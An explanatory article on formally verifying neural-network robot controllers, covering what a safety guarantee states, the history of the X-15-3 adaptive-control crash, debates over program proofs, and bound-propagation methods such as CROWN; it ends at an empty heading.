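# Formal verification and theoretical guarantees for learned robots before deployment

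## What a safety guarantee for a learned robot says

Formal verification of learned robots is the attempt to prove mathematically, before a robot is deployed, that the neural network controlling it will never cause certain harmful situations. The field grew out of computer science, where researchers prove that programs and circuits meet their specifications, and control engineering, where engineers prove that an autopilot or a motor controller keeps a machine steady. Their methods suited controllers that a person had written as rules or equations. A neural network is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps with no such rules to read, and its behaviour depends on anywhere from a dozen to billions of numbers set by training.

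### From training to the closed loop

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns a robot's observations into motor commands. Engineers usually train one by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, they record a person operating the robot and adjust a neural network until its commands match the recorded ones. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward.

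*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) describes an emergency-braking system that is a typical case of reinforcement learning. A simulated car starts about 100 metres from an obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h. One network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the obstacle. A braking controller takes that estimate and the car's speed, and outputs a braking force. Training ran for 1,000 simulated drives and rewarded stopping between 1 and 3 metres short of the obstacle.

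A controller trained this way can still crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the reward on the drives that happen to occur gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. The reward may also be a poor description of what its designers wanted, in which case training can produce a controller that behaves badly despite earning a high reward.

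After training, the controller runs in a loop. Sensors measure, the network computes a command, the motors carry it out, the robot moves, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call the controller and the physical system together the closed loop, because each command changes what the controller observes next. In the notation of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the loop is

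x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, π is the controller, and f is the dynamics model, meaning the equations or simulator that give the next state. A proof about π alone is rarely enough. A slightly late braking command does no harm by itself, but it leaves the car closer and faster at the next measurement.

### A cart and a wall

For example, a cart is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Its command u lies between −2 and 2 m/s², where positive values mean braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed drops at rate u. The cart has no reverse gear, so braking at a standstill keeps it still.

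*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) works through the same problem for a car approaching a stop sign, and the same reasoning applies to the cart. Under full braking, the cart takes v/2 seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/4 metres. It can therefore always stop if d ≥ v²/4. At 2 m/s it needs 1 metre, and at 4 m/s it needs 4.

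This is a stronger condition than not having hit anything yet. A cart 0.9 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s has touched nothing, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Kresse and colleagues use the term losing set for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. The command that made the collision unavoidable may have come many steps earlier, so a safety proof has to cover whole trajectories rather than each command in isolation.

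A neural network controlling the cart has not been programmed with the rule d ≥ v²/4; at best, it has learned something close in training. If it brakes too late from one starting state in every 200, a hundred test runs from random starts will still all pass about 61 per cent of the time. More runs lower that chance, and a deliberate search for failures, called falsification, lowers it further. But distance and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many starting states, and tests can reach only finitely many. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that when falsification finds no counterexample, one may still exist. A proof covers all the starting states because it reasons about sets of states instead of single runs.

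### The four terms of a guarantee

Nearly every safety proof for a learned robot has the same form:

> For every starting state in a set X₀ and every disturbance in a set W, the trajectory of the model M never enters the unsafe set U.

In symbols, for all x(0) in X₀ and all w(0), w(1), … in W, the state x(t) stays outside U at every time t, where x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)). The function f is the model M written as an equation, and it takes the output of the controller π as an input. Notation varies between research groups, but *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), for instance, lists the same ingredients: initial states, dynamics, admissible perturbations, a network controller and unsafe states. Readers need to know X₀, W, M and U to judge a claim that a robot is "provably safe", because the value of the claim depends on them.

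If X₀ contains all speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and all distances from 1 to 5 metres, every state in it satisfies d ≥ v²/4, so a guarantee is possible. If X₀ also included the state 0.5 metres at 2 m/s, no controller could meet the guarantee. The proof does not cover a cart that starts at 3 m/s. It is easy to make X₀ too narrow. In *Deployable Robotics (Part II)*, a lecture on testing robots that load dishes, Tedrake describes a simulation in which the racks the robot was not handling all started at position zero until a fix made them start at random positions.

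W is the set of disturbances the guarantee covers, such as slopes, gusts and sensor noise. If the floor can tilt enough to add 0.2 m/s² towards the wall, full braking slows the cart at only 1.8 m/s². The stopping distance becomes v²/3.6, so at 2 m/s the cart needs 1.11 metres. A controller proved safe from exactly 1 metre on a level floor can hit the wall on the tilted floor. The guarantee doesn't depend on how likely a disturbance is. It holds for every disturbance in W, including the worst, but may fail for a common one that W leaves out.

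The model M includes timing as well as mechanics. A digital controller issues a command and holds it for a fixed interval before issuing the next. Kresse and colleagues build this into their model and check the system's states between commands. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second, and the network commands full acceleration once when the cart is moving at 2 m/s. Before any correction can arrive, the cart has covered 0.21 metres and reached 2.2 m/s, and it needs another 1.21 metres to stop. The total is 1.42 metres, whereas a model without the interval would give 1 metre. The real cart can also differ from M in ways that nobody wrote down, which engineers call model mismatch.

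That leaves U, which for the cart is d < 0, so stopping with the bumper just touching the wall counts as safe. U contains only the states that somebody thought to include. Because d and v don't describe a person standing in the cart's path, the cart could hit one without violating its specification, the precise statement of what it must always or never do. Quesel and colleagues say a major benefit of formal verification is that it forces people to find and formalise such properties. That seems right for a cart, but for a robot in a kitchen, finding and formalising them may be the hardest part of the job. Manganaris and colleagues observe that complete and correct specifications get harder to write as systems get harder to model.

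The duration of a guarantee also matters, because many proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. In the benchmark problems on which Akinwande and colleagues compared verification tools, that number ranges from 10 to 50. With a command every tenth of a second, 50 steps is five seconds of driving. A proof without a time limit needs an extra argument. Kresse and colleagues, for example, compute the set of states that the loop may occupy at each step. Once the next set fits inside the current set, no later step can add a new state, so the guarantee holds for all time.

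### What a verifier can return

A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every case, given enough time. Researchers usually give up completeness rather than soundness, since an unsound verifier is of little use as a source of guarantees. Complete methods exist for narrower questions, such as whether a network alone can produce a forbidden output for inputs in a given range. Quesel and colleagues note that full automation is provably impossible in general for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

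Verifiers get around this by replacing the reachable set, meaning all the states the closed loop can enter, with a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set doesn't overlap U, neither does the reachable set, so the proof is sound. But this method can raise false alarms. For example, the cart might always stay at least 5 centimetres from the wall, while the larger set extends 2 centimetres beyond it. The proof would then fail even though the controller is safe.

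Verification has three possible results, called "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" in the tool that Li and colleagues describe. Only a "falsified" result comes with an actual violation. Akinwande and colleagues stress that an inconclusive result does not mean the system is unsafe.

### Verification and validation, safety and stability

Engineers distinguish between checking that a machine meets its requirements and checking that those requirements are the right ones. NASA's systems engineering guidance calls the first verification and the second validation, which has to show that a product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA accepts tests, inspections, demonstrations and analysis as verification. Formal verification is much stricter because it requires a proof about a model. For the cart, a proof that d never falls below zero is verification. Deciding whether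 the cart may stop just short of the wall in a hospital corridor is validation, and engineers can't decide that by proving a theorem about d and v.

Both kinds of work go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Tedrake's example is ACAS II, an onboard system that reduces the risk of mid-air collision between aircraft. Analysts used a model of aircraft encounters based on European radar data to calculate how far the system's logic cut the risk, assuming that it tracked other aircraft perfectly and that pilots responded ideally. In the safety case, they stated these assumptions explicitly and combined the result with estimated probabilities for the other things that could go wrong.

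Safety also differs from stability. A system is safe if certain things never happen, and stable if it settles at a target state and returns there after a disturbance. A cart that stays parked 5 metres from the wall is safe, but it fails at its job if it was meant to deliver something. A drone that reliably returns to its hovering point is stable, but on its way back it may fly through a space where someone is standing.

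To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step of the closed loop. To prove safety, they look for a barrier function B that is at most zero where the system starts, is positive throughout U, and cannot rise above zero while the system runs. For the cart, the natural candidate for B is v²/4 − d. Some specifications also require the robot to reach a goal while avoiding U.

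### The controllers in use

Learned controllers differ in size by a factor of billions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) analyses a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output that keeps a simple system stable. Many networks that steer a vehicle or balance a machine are also small by the standards of modern AI. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot actions, are much larger. Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has under a billion. RT-2, which introduced the term in 2023, has 55 billion and runs at one to three steps a second. Some of these models score almost perfectly on standard benchmarks but fail after small changes to the scene. The set-based proofs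 that Manganaris and colleagues survey mostly concern far simpler systems, such as simulated quadrotors and simplified cars.

For the cart, M consists of two short equations. For a robot that acts on camera images, M would have to predict what the cameras will record after each movement in every room the guarantee is meant to cover.

### Three kinds of assurance

Proof before deployment is the most demanding kind of assurance. Engineers use the finished network and the model M to prove that the guarantee holds for every run within its scope, before any of those runs take place. If the proof fails, they can retrain or repair the controller before it can cause harm.

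Run-time enforcement places a simpler safety mechanism around the network and leaves the network itself unproved. A monitor detects signs of trouble and halts the robot, while a safety filter replaces dangerous commands. Before passing on each command, a filter on the cart would check whether d ≥ v²/4 will still hold when the next command is due, and would brake fully if not. The network can then be any size, since no one needs to analyse it. The filter needs a proof instead, and its guarantee has its own X₀, W, M and U. That guarantee also depends on measuring d and v correctly while the cart is moving, which a proof on paper can assume.

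Statistical evidence comes from trials, on the real robot or in simulation. A typical result is "with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one run in a hundred ends in a collision". This result applies to a probability distribution over conditions, not to every condition in X₀ and W. Trials on the real robot need no M, but they can be slow and dangerous. In simulation, the simulator serves as M. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the usual reason for relying on simulation: autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification, and testing them in the real world during development can be too risky. The methods they survey search for failures, look for the most likely failure, or estimate how often failures occur.

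In Tedrake's experience with the dish-loading robot, the first bugs that simulated testing found were in the simulator. Up to the time of the lecture, plain random sampling had been enough to find the robot's own faults, and the team ended up making the simulated tests harder than the real kitchen. Optimisation algorithms can find rarer failures, but the performance bounds they produce are, in Tedrake's words, "only empirical -- and often weak".

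## Is the demand for proof a reaction to AI that promised too much?

One way to resist the demand for proof is to explain it away. The following argument is a reconstruction, and no particular author should be held to it:

> 1. Researchers promised too much from machines that adjust themselves, learn or reason.
> 2. Those machines failed, sometimes fatally.
> 3. Disappointed engineers and funders then demanded proofs.
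> 4. The demand therefore reflects disappointment, and safety does not really require proof.

If this is right, engineers with better controllers can ignore a demand that grew out of worse ones.

Adaptive flight control is a good test of the argument, because its history includes high hopes, a death and many proofs. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. The controllers of the 1950s are related to neural networks, although they were not neural networks themselves. Åström (1996), in *Adaptive control around 1960*, counts the desire to build systems that learn among the field's original motives. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, point out that early adaptive controllers used the same kind of gradient rule as early pattern recognition, including Bernard Widrow's work that led towards neural networks.

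### The "brave era"

A fast aircraft is hard to control because the same tail movement has a large effect in thick air and almost none at the edge of space. A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. A gain that suits high altitude is dangerously strong at low altitude, so in the 1950s the US Air Force wanted autopilots that would find the right gain by themselves.

Control engineers later called this period the brave era. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) repeats a description of it as having "a very short path from idea to flight test". Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control* (2020), sum up its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system, simulate and fly!"

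The best-known product of the era was the MH-96, which Honeywell built and NASA flew on one of its three X-15 rocket planes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pilot's stick movement went into a small electronic model of an ideal aircraft, which responded smoothly with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared the model's rotation with the real aircraft's, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. With a high enough gain, the X-15 would follow the model closely regardless of air conditions.

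Too high a gain makes a feedback loop oscillate, because each correction arrives late and overshoots. Honeywell's engineers used this oscillation as a measuring instrument. A filter picked out vibration near the frequency at which instability would begin, and a circuit compared its size with a fixed threshold. In the notation of Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, the circuit computed

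y = |filtered controller output| − k_set

and lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. The gain therefore hovered at the verge of instability, wherever the verge happened to be, and the controller needed no measurements of the air.

The phrase "hack a system" is a little unfair to the people involved. Feasibility studies began in 1956, two other aircraft types carried early versions, and engineers connected the MH-96 hardware to a full-size X-15 simulator, where they found and fixed several faults before the first flight in December 1961. But they had no analysis showing under which conditions the gain changer would keep the loop stable.

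The evidence that the MH-96 was oversold is modest. It had only two persistent failures in 65 flights, and in NASA's report a pilot judged it vastly superior to the fixed-gain system in ballistic flight and during re-entry. Thompson and Welsh were less enthusiastic in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 account from the same NASA centre. Pilots gave the fixed-gain X-15s similar ratings in most other phases of flight, and the gain was usually not at its critical value. Thompson and Welsh wrote that, in theory, the adaptive feature was meant to work regardless of practical compromises in the rest of the aircraft. On two flights before the last one it did not, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

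### The last flight of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, a B-52 released X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams, at 45,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the flight to the second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing and sent electrical noise through the aircraft.

The gain changer could not distinguish this noise from the onset of instability, so it reduced the gain. The reduction would have mattered little in thick air, but above the atmosphere the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters, which the MH-96 switched on when the average gain rose above 90 per cent and off when it fell below 60 per cent. According to Thompson and Welsh, the automatic thrusters were therefore off for nearly the whole ballistic part of the flight, and Adams had no cockpit indication of this.

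The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams took over with the manual thrusters but apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned further away. Ground control kept telling him he looked good. At 240,000 feet, the X-15 was descending sideways and went into a spin.

The X-15 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, diving upside down. During the spin, the gains had climbed to their maximum because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the vibration that normally brought them down. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air quickly thickened. Instead, the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Since the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, Adams had no effective control of either. The aircraft broke up 53 seconds after he reported the spin, and he was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the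 X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident, as of 2014, involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

According to Åström's slides, the controller failed to raise its gain fast enough. That fits the climb, but in the final dive the gain was too high. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation caused the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. They also blame managers for not requiring environmental testing of the experiment, and ground controllers for not aborting the flight, which could probably have saved it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes electrical, control and instrument failures that contributed to the pilot's decisions. The historical argument is therefore right that the self-adjusting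 controller failed, but that failure was one of several causes of the accident.

### Proofs before and after the crash

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that disappointment then produced a demand for proofs. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room and screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Thompson and Welsh advised designers to make sure that an adaptive system had distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one. That is a sensible demand for simplicity, but it isn't a demand for proof.

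The proofs had also started earlier. Annaswamy and Fradkov date the first ones to 1963–66, before the crash, and give a technical reason for them. Many adaptive controllers of the time used the MIT rule, which adjusts a setting θ in whichever direction reduces the current error e:

dθ/dt = −k e ∇e

where ∇e is the rate at which the error changes with θ. This sounds safe, but the rule can make the whole loop unstable, especially when there is a delay between measuring the error and adjusting θ. Several researchers therefore turned the design process around. They first chose a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that proves stability, and then derived an adjustment rule that could never increase it.

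Hovakimyan and colleagues work through a simple version. A system with one state x has an unknown constant θ in its dynamics:

dx/dt = −a x + b(u + θx)

Here a and b are known positive numbers and u is the command. The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ of the unknown constant and subtracts its effect, so u = −θ̂x + kr, where r is the target and k = a/b. If the estimate were perfect, x would follow an ideal response x_m. Let e = x_m − x be the tracking error and let θ̃ = θ̂ − θ be the estimation error. The two are linked by de/dt = −ae + bθ̃x. Now take

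V = e²/2 + bθ̃²/(2Γ)

where Γ sets the speed of adaptation. As V changes over time, the term bθ̃x contributes bθ̃xe, whose sign nobody can know in advance. If the designer sets dθ̂/dt = −Γxe, the second part of V contributes exactly −bθ̃xe, and the two cancel. What remains is

dV/dt = −ae²

which is never positive. Both errors therefore stay bounded, and a further argument shows that e shrinks to zero. The controller does not have to learn the true θ, and may never do so.

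General versions took much longer. Åström lists a new scheme by Monopoli in 1974, counterexamples by Feuer and Morse in 1978, and then stability proofs by several groups in 1979 and 1980. The crash probably made this work seem more urgent. Dydek and colleagues write of sobering lessons that turned the field towards stable designs, and say the crash highlighted the MH-96's lack of a stability proof. But people were already looking for these proofs while X-15-3 was still flying successfully, because they could see that the adjustment rules were unreliable.

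### A "provably correct" X-15

In a 2008 paper, Dydek and colleagues asked what would have happened if engineers had designed the X-15's controller with modern theory. They simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller, introduced a fault, and then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller they call provably correct.

Dydek and colleagues simulated a fault in which the right-hand tail surface lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the run. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude, and went into a spin, and the gain system oscillated. With the new controller, it completed the manoeuvre nearly as well as it did without the fault. In the real flight, the planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive and the aircraft recovered from the spin, but neither happened in the simulation with the MH-96.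 Dydek and colleagues attribute the real recovery to piloting techniques beyond the scope of their simulated controller.

Their introduction makes the stronger claim that with today's controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. The simulation cannot support that, because it tests one fault on one planned trajectory, and the proof applies to the aircraft's equations linearised around such a trajectory. The new controller was also designed to handle this kind of fault, since its equations include a matrix for lost control effectiveness.

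A more serious problem is that the simulation may model the wrong fault. In Thompson and Welsh's account, noise lowered the gains, disabled two of the servos for about five seconds, and kept the thrusters off when the aircraft needed them. They do not report a lasting loss of one tail surface. The simulation's four control inputs are the engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder, so it has no thrusters. It reproduces much of the accident's outward course, but that does not show that it reproduces the cause. The abstract of the journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and refers to what "might have led" to the crash.

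### When the guarantees were oversold

Control theory had its own disappointments, and they came from theorems that were perfectly true.

Linear-quadratic control was the pride of the field in the 1960s and 1970s. An engineer writes down a linear model and a cost function that adds up squared errors and squared effort, then solves for the controller that minimizes it. If the controller can measure the whole state of the system, this method (LQR) has a generous safety margin, and the loop stays stable when the motors respond with anything from half the modelled strength upwards. Real sensors are noisy and miss some of the state, so engineers added an optimal estimator and called the combination LQG.

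In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a short paper called *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*. Its abstract read "There are none." His counterexample is an unstable system with two states. Let m be the real strength of the motor divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 means the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

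where f grows as the designer penalises errors more heavily and d grows as the designer assumes larger random disturbances. With d = f = 10, the first condition fails as soon as m exceeds 1.01. A motor slightly more than 1 per cent stronger than expected makes the "optimal" loop unstable. If d and f are larger, the margin is smaller still. The controller is still optimal for the model, but optimality says nothing about a motor that differs from the model.

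Adaptive control had a similar shock in 1982, only two or three years after the general stability proofs. Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated adaptive controllers on a system almost as simple as the proofs assumed, but with additional fast dynamics that the proofs left out. Sinusoidal commands or small persistent disturbances could make the controller's settings drift until the loop became unstable. The term −ae² in the calculation above depends on the equation for x being exactly right apart from θ, and the additional dynamics in Rohrs's example made that equation inexact.

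Hovakimyan and colleagues consider Rohrs's explanation of the instability incomplete but accept his main point, that the algorithms of the time could not guarantee robustness. Many researchers responded by changing the adjustment rules. One common change pulls the settings back when they grow past a fixed bound, and the redesigned X-15 controller includes such a rule.

This complicates the historical argument. When proofs disappointed control theorists, they responded by proving more, with weaker assumptions, so disappointment with learning machines can't fully explain the demand for proof.

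### What happened when AI itself disappointed

Artificial intelligence was promoted more heavily than adaptive autopilots were. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that results had fallen far short of the promises, particularly in robotics and language. He gave combinatorial explosion as a technical reason, because methods that worked on toy problems became hopeless as the number of possibilities multiplied.

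In *A crisis of expectations* (Robohub, 2013), the roboticist Alan Winfield writes that Lighthill's report led to a more or less complete cancellation of British AI research in 1974. A few universities carried on. The funders had wanted useful results, and when these did not arrive, they withdrew the money rather than asking for theorems.

Winfield feared in 2013 that robotics was heading the same way. In his account, researchers felt almost obliged to over-promise in grant applications, journalists described robots that think and feel, and the public believed that hard problems were already solved. That is good evidence that roboticists have oversold their machines. But his remedies are honest public explanation, correcting journalists and restraint in proposals, rather than formal proof.

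A dispute over missile defence fits the historical argument more closely. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US Strategic Defense Initiative, which planned to shoot down nuclear missiles under computer control. In the essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the job. The system would have to work the first time, without a realistic test beforehand, against an enemy with unknown tactics. Some supporters hoped that AI would help. Parnas answered that the rule-based AI programs of the time relied on rules of thumb developed by trial and error, and that their behaviour in new situations was especially hard to predict.

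Parnas did respond to inflated claims for AI by demanding grounds for trust, but he thought that neither AI nor proof could provide them. In another of the essays, he rejected program verification because proofs existed only for much smaller programs and there was no precise specification of what a missile-defence system had to do.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists had been arguing about the demand for proof since the 1970s. The movement to prove programs correct grew mainly out of delays, high costs and errors in ordinary software, and had little to do with AI.

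Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, finding errors along the way. Nobody will do this for a proof that a large program is correct, they argued, because such proofs are long and dull, so these proofs cannot earn the same trust.

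Proof-checking software has addressed much of that objection. A small, well-tested checker can reliably check millions of tedious steps. But it checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so people still have to validate the specification and the model.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about a program as a mathematical object, but a program running on a physical computer is a causal process, and no deduction can establish how a physical thing will behave. At most, we can prove that it will behave correctly if the hardware matches its description. Several leading verification researchers reacted furiously and said Fetzer had attacked a claim that none of them made. They had a point, because competent verifiers know that a proof is about a model, though buyers of verified products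 may not.

Researchers at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof of its design. Avra Cohn at Cambridge carried out much of the machine-checked work. She proved that an intermediate description of the chip met its top-level specification, and she proved part of the next step down, to a more detailed design. The proof did not cover the circuits themselves, and in 1989 Cohn warned that the word "verified" was misleading people about what had been shown. Charter Technologies, a company that had bought rights to the chip, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof were false. Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

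This did not depend on anyone finding a fatal flaw in VIPER. Cohn's theorems were sound, but advertising the processor as "proved" suggested that proofs connected the specification all the way down to the silicon, and the proofs for the lower levels were missing.

### Two current versions

Michael Fisher's *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter* (2025) comes closest to connecting hype with verification. Fisher is a computer scientist at Manchester who co-chairs a technical committee on verifying autonomous systems. He expects over-promising to end in a collapse of confidence that could also damage robotics. He advises keeping robotics distinct from data-driven AI and letting symbolic components, whose rules people can inspect and verify, make all critical decisions.

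There are two arguments here. The first is a forecast about bubbles and funding, and it relies partly on a description of AI as useful mainly for recognising and generating patterns. That description no longer fits the AI systems of late 2026. The second is that any claim of correctness for a data-driven system is inherently probabilistic and usually rests on an unknown distribution of data, so engineers cannot rely on such a system for safety-critical decisions. The strength of this second argument does not depend on whether AI companies kept their promises.

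The claim seems too strong as it stands. Some properties of small neural networks can be proved for every input in a range, without relying on probabilities. Moving the decision to a symbolic component also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Engineers can verify a rule that says "stop if a person is within two metres", but if a neural network has to detect the person, the robot's safety still depends on how reliably the network does so.

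Ben Recht, who teaches machine learning and control at Berkeley, attributes the demand for proof to a difference of temperament between fields rather than to the reaction described in the historical argument. In *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post from March, Recht (2026) describes AI as a culture that builds things and patches the bugs as they appear, whereas control theorists want the mathematics first because their typical product is an aeroplane. He is critical of both. He says optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor", partly because of Doyle's counterexample. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, which is close to how Tedrake's team worked on its dish-loading robot.

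In April, *Reticulating Splines* (Recht, 2026) explained why simulation is not an easy solution. A simulator has to be accurate about the details that matter to the closed loop, but engineers usually can't know in advance which details those are, and they can't always measure them. An expensive robot runs with its low-level controllers switched on, so its data show only the combined behaviour of robot and controller.

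For example, suppose the controller always commands u = −0.5x, where x is the robot's error. A robot that follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) will halve its error at every step. So will a robot that follows x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 3u(t), since 2 − 1.5 is also 0.5. An engineer cannot tell the two apart from data collected under this controller, however much there is. If the command changes to u = −1.2x, the first robot's error shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, while the second robot's error grows by 60 per cent. An engineer who had fitted the first model to the second robot could therefore prove the new controller stable when it is not.

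Recht notes that the software habit of patching mistakes drives control theorists mad but has worked very well so far. How well it works depends on how much harm a mistake does. A team can patch a robot that drops a plate and try again the next day, but a later fix could not help Adams, who died.

### Where a demand comes from and whether it is right

The record supports the claims that people oversold intelligent and self-adjusting machines and that some of these machines failed, though the evidence of overselling is clearer for AI and robotics than for the MH-96. But it does not show that disappointment created the demand for proof. Lighthill's funders cut budgets, the X-15 investigators asked for better instruments and simpler controllers, and Parnas had no more faith in proofs than in AI. The mathematicians who wanted proofs had started before the X-15 crash. The wish to prove that a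 controller is stable is also much older than AI, as James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of steam-engine governors in 1868.

Engineers also make similar demands of controllers that nobody has hyped. Hovakimyan and colleagues describe how flight control certification in commercial aviation relies on stability margins, which engineers calculate for non-adaptive controllers at every operating point. These calculations fall short of formal verification, but they too are mathematical evidence about a model, and engineers have to repeat them for each new aircraft.

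Even if the demand for proof had begun as a reaction to AI that promised too much, it could still be justified. Massachusetts introduced strict boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. Grief and anger helped to pass the rules, but boilers have to hold their pressure regardless of why the rules were passed. Judging a safety requirement means asking which failures it would prevent, how much it would cost, and whether something cheaper would prevent them too.

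The origin of the demand for proof matters only when someone argues that proof must be necessary because serious engineers have always insisted on it. If they insisted only because an earlier generation felt cheated by AI that promised too much, their insistence would be poor evidence. The engineering arguments for proof would not be affected.

For X-15-3, the engineering argument is fairly good. The gain changer could respond wrongly when large commands saturated the electronics, as had happened on two earlier flights. An attempt to prove the MH-96 stable with its real limits on surface speed would have failed because of this problem, and the failure would have been a useful warning. The same proof would not have covered an untested motor arcing in a wing-tip pod, a display with two modes, or a ground controller telling Adams that his heading was fine.

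## Computing everything a neural controller can do

A neural network is a long list of numbers, with no circuit diagram from which to start a stability proof, as there was for the MH-96. Engineers instead take a box of states, bound every command the network could give in it, and then bound every state those commands could lead to. Repeating this step gives a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from the original box. Researchers have made the most progress on bounding the commands, which involves only the network.

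### On, off and 2³⁰⁰ combinations

Verifiers cope best with networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total z through

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So a unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a single linear function, and its largest output over a box of inputs is easy to compute. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

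Most combinations never occur for any input, and good algorithms skip many of the rest. Still, the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, which means that no known algorithm is fast for every network. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe exact methods that pass flat-sided shapes called polytopes through the network. In the worst case, the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units.

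### Intervals and lines

The cheapest alternative is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. For example, take the two-unit network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

with x between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2. This is sound but loose. The two units are never on together, so y is simply the absolute value of x, and its true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic loses the fact that both units depend on the same x.

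Splitting the inputs at x = 0 recovers the exact range of y with two simple calculations. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second unit's output is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. When x is between -1 and 0, the two units swap roles, and y again lies between 0 and 1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x without splitting. Suppose a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of ReLU(z) is then a line with one bend, and it lies between two straight lines:

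αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is any slope from 0 to 1. A method called CROWN combines such lines layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the network's original input, one below the output and one above it. In the example, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2 and the upper line for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. When CROWN adds them, x cancels and the upper bound is 1, which is exact.

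The choice of α can determine whether a proof succeeds. The function ReLU(x) − x/2 equals half the absolute value of x, so it is never negative. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound over the same range is −0.5. With α = 0.5, it is 0, the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes automatically.

### Exact methods and branch and bound

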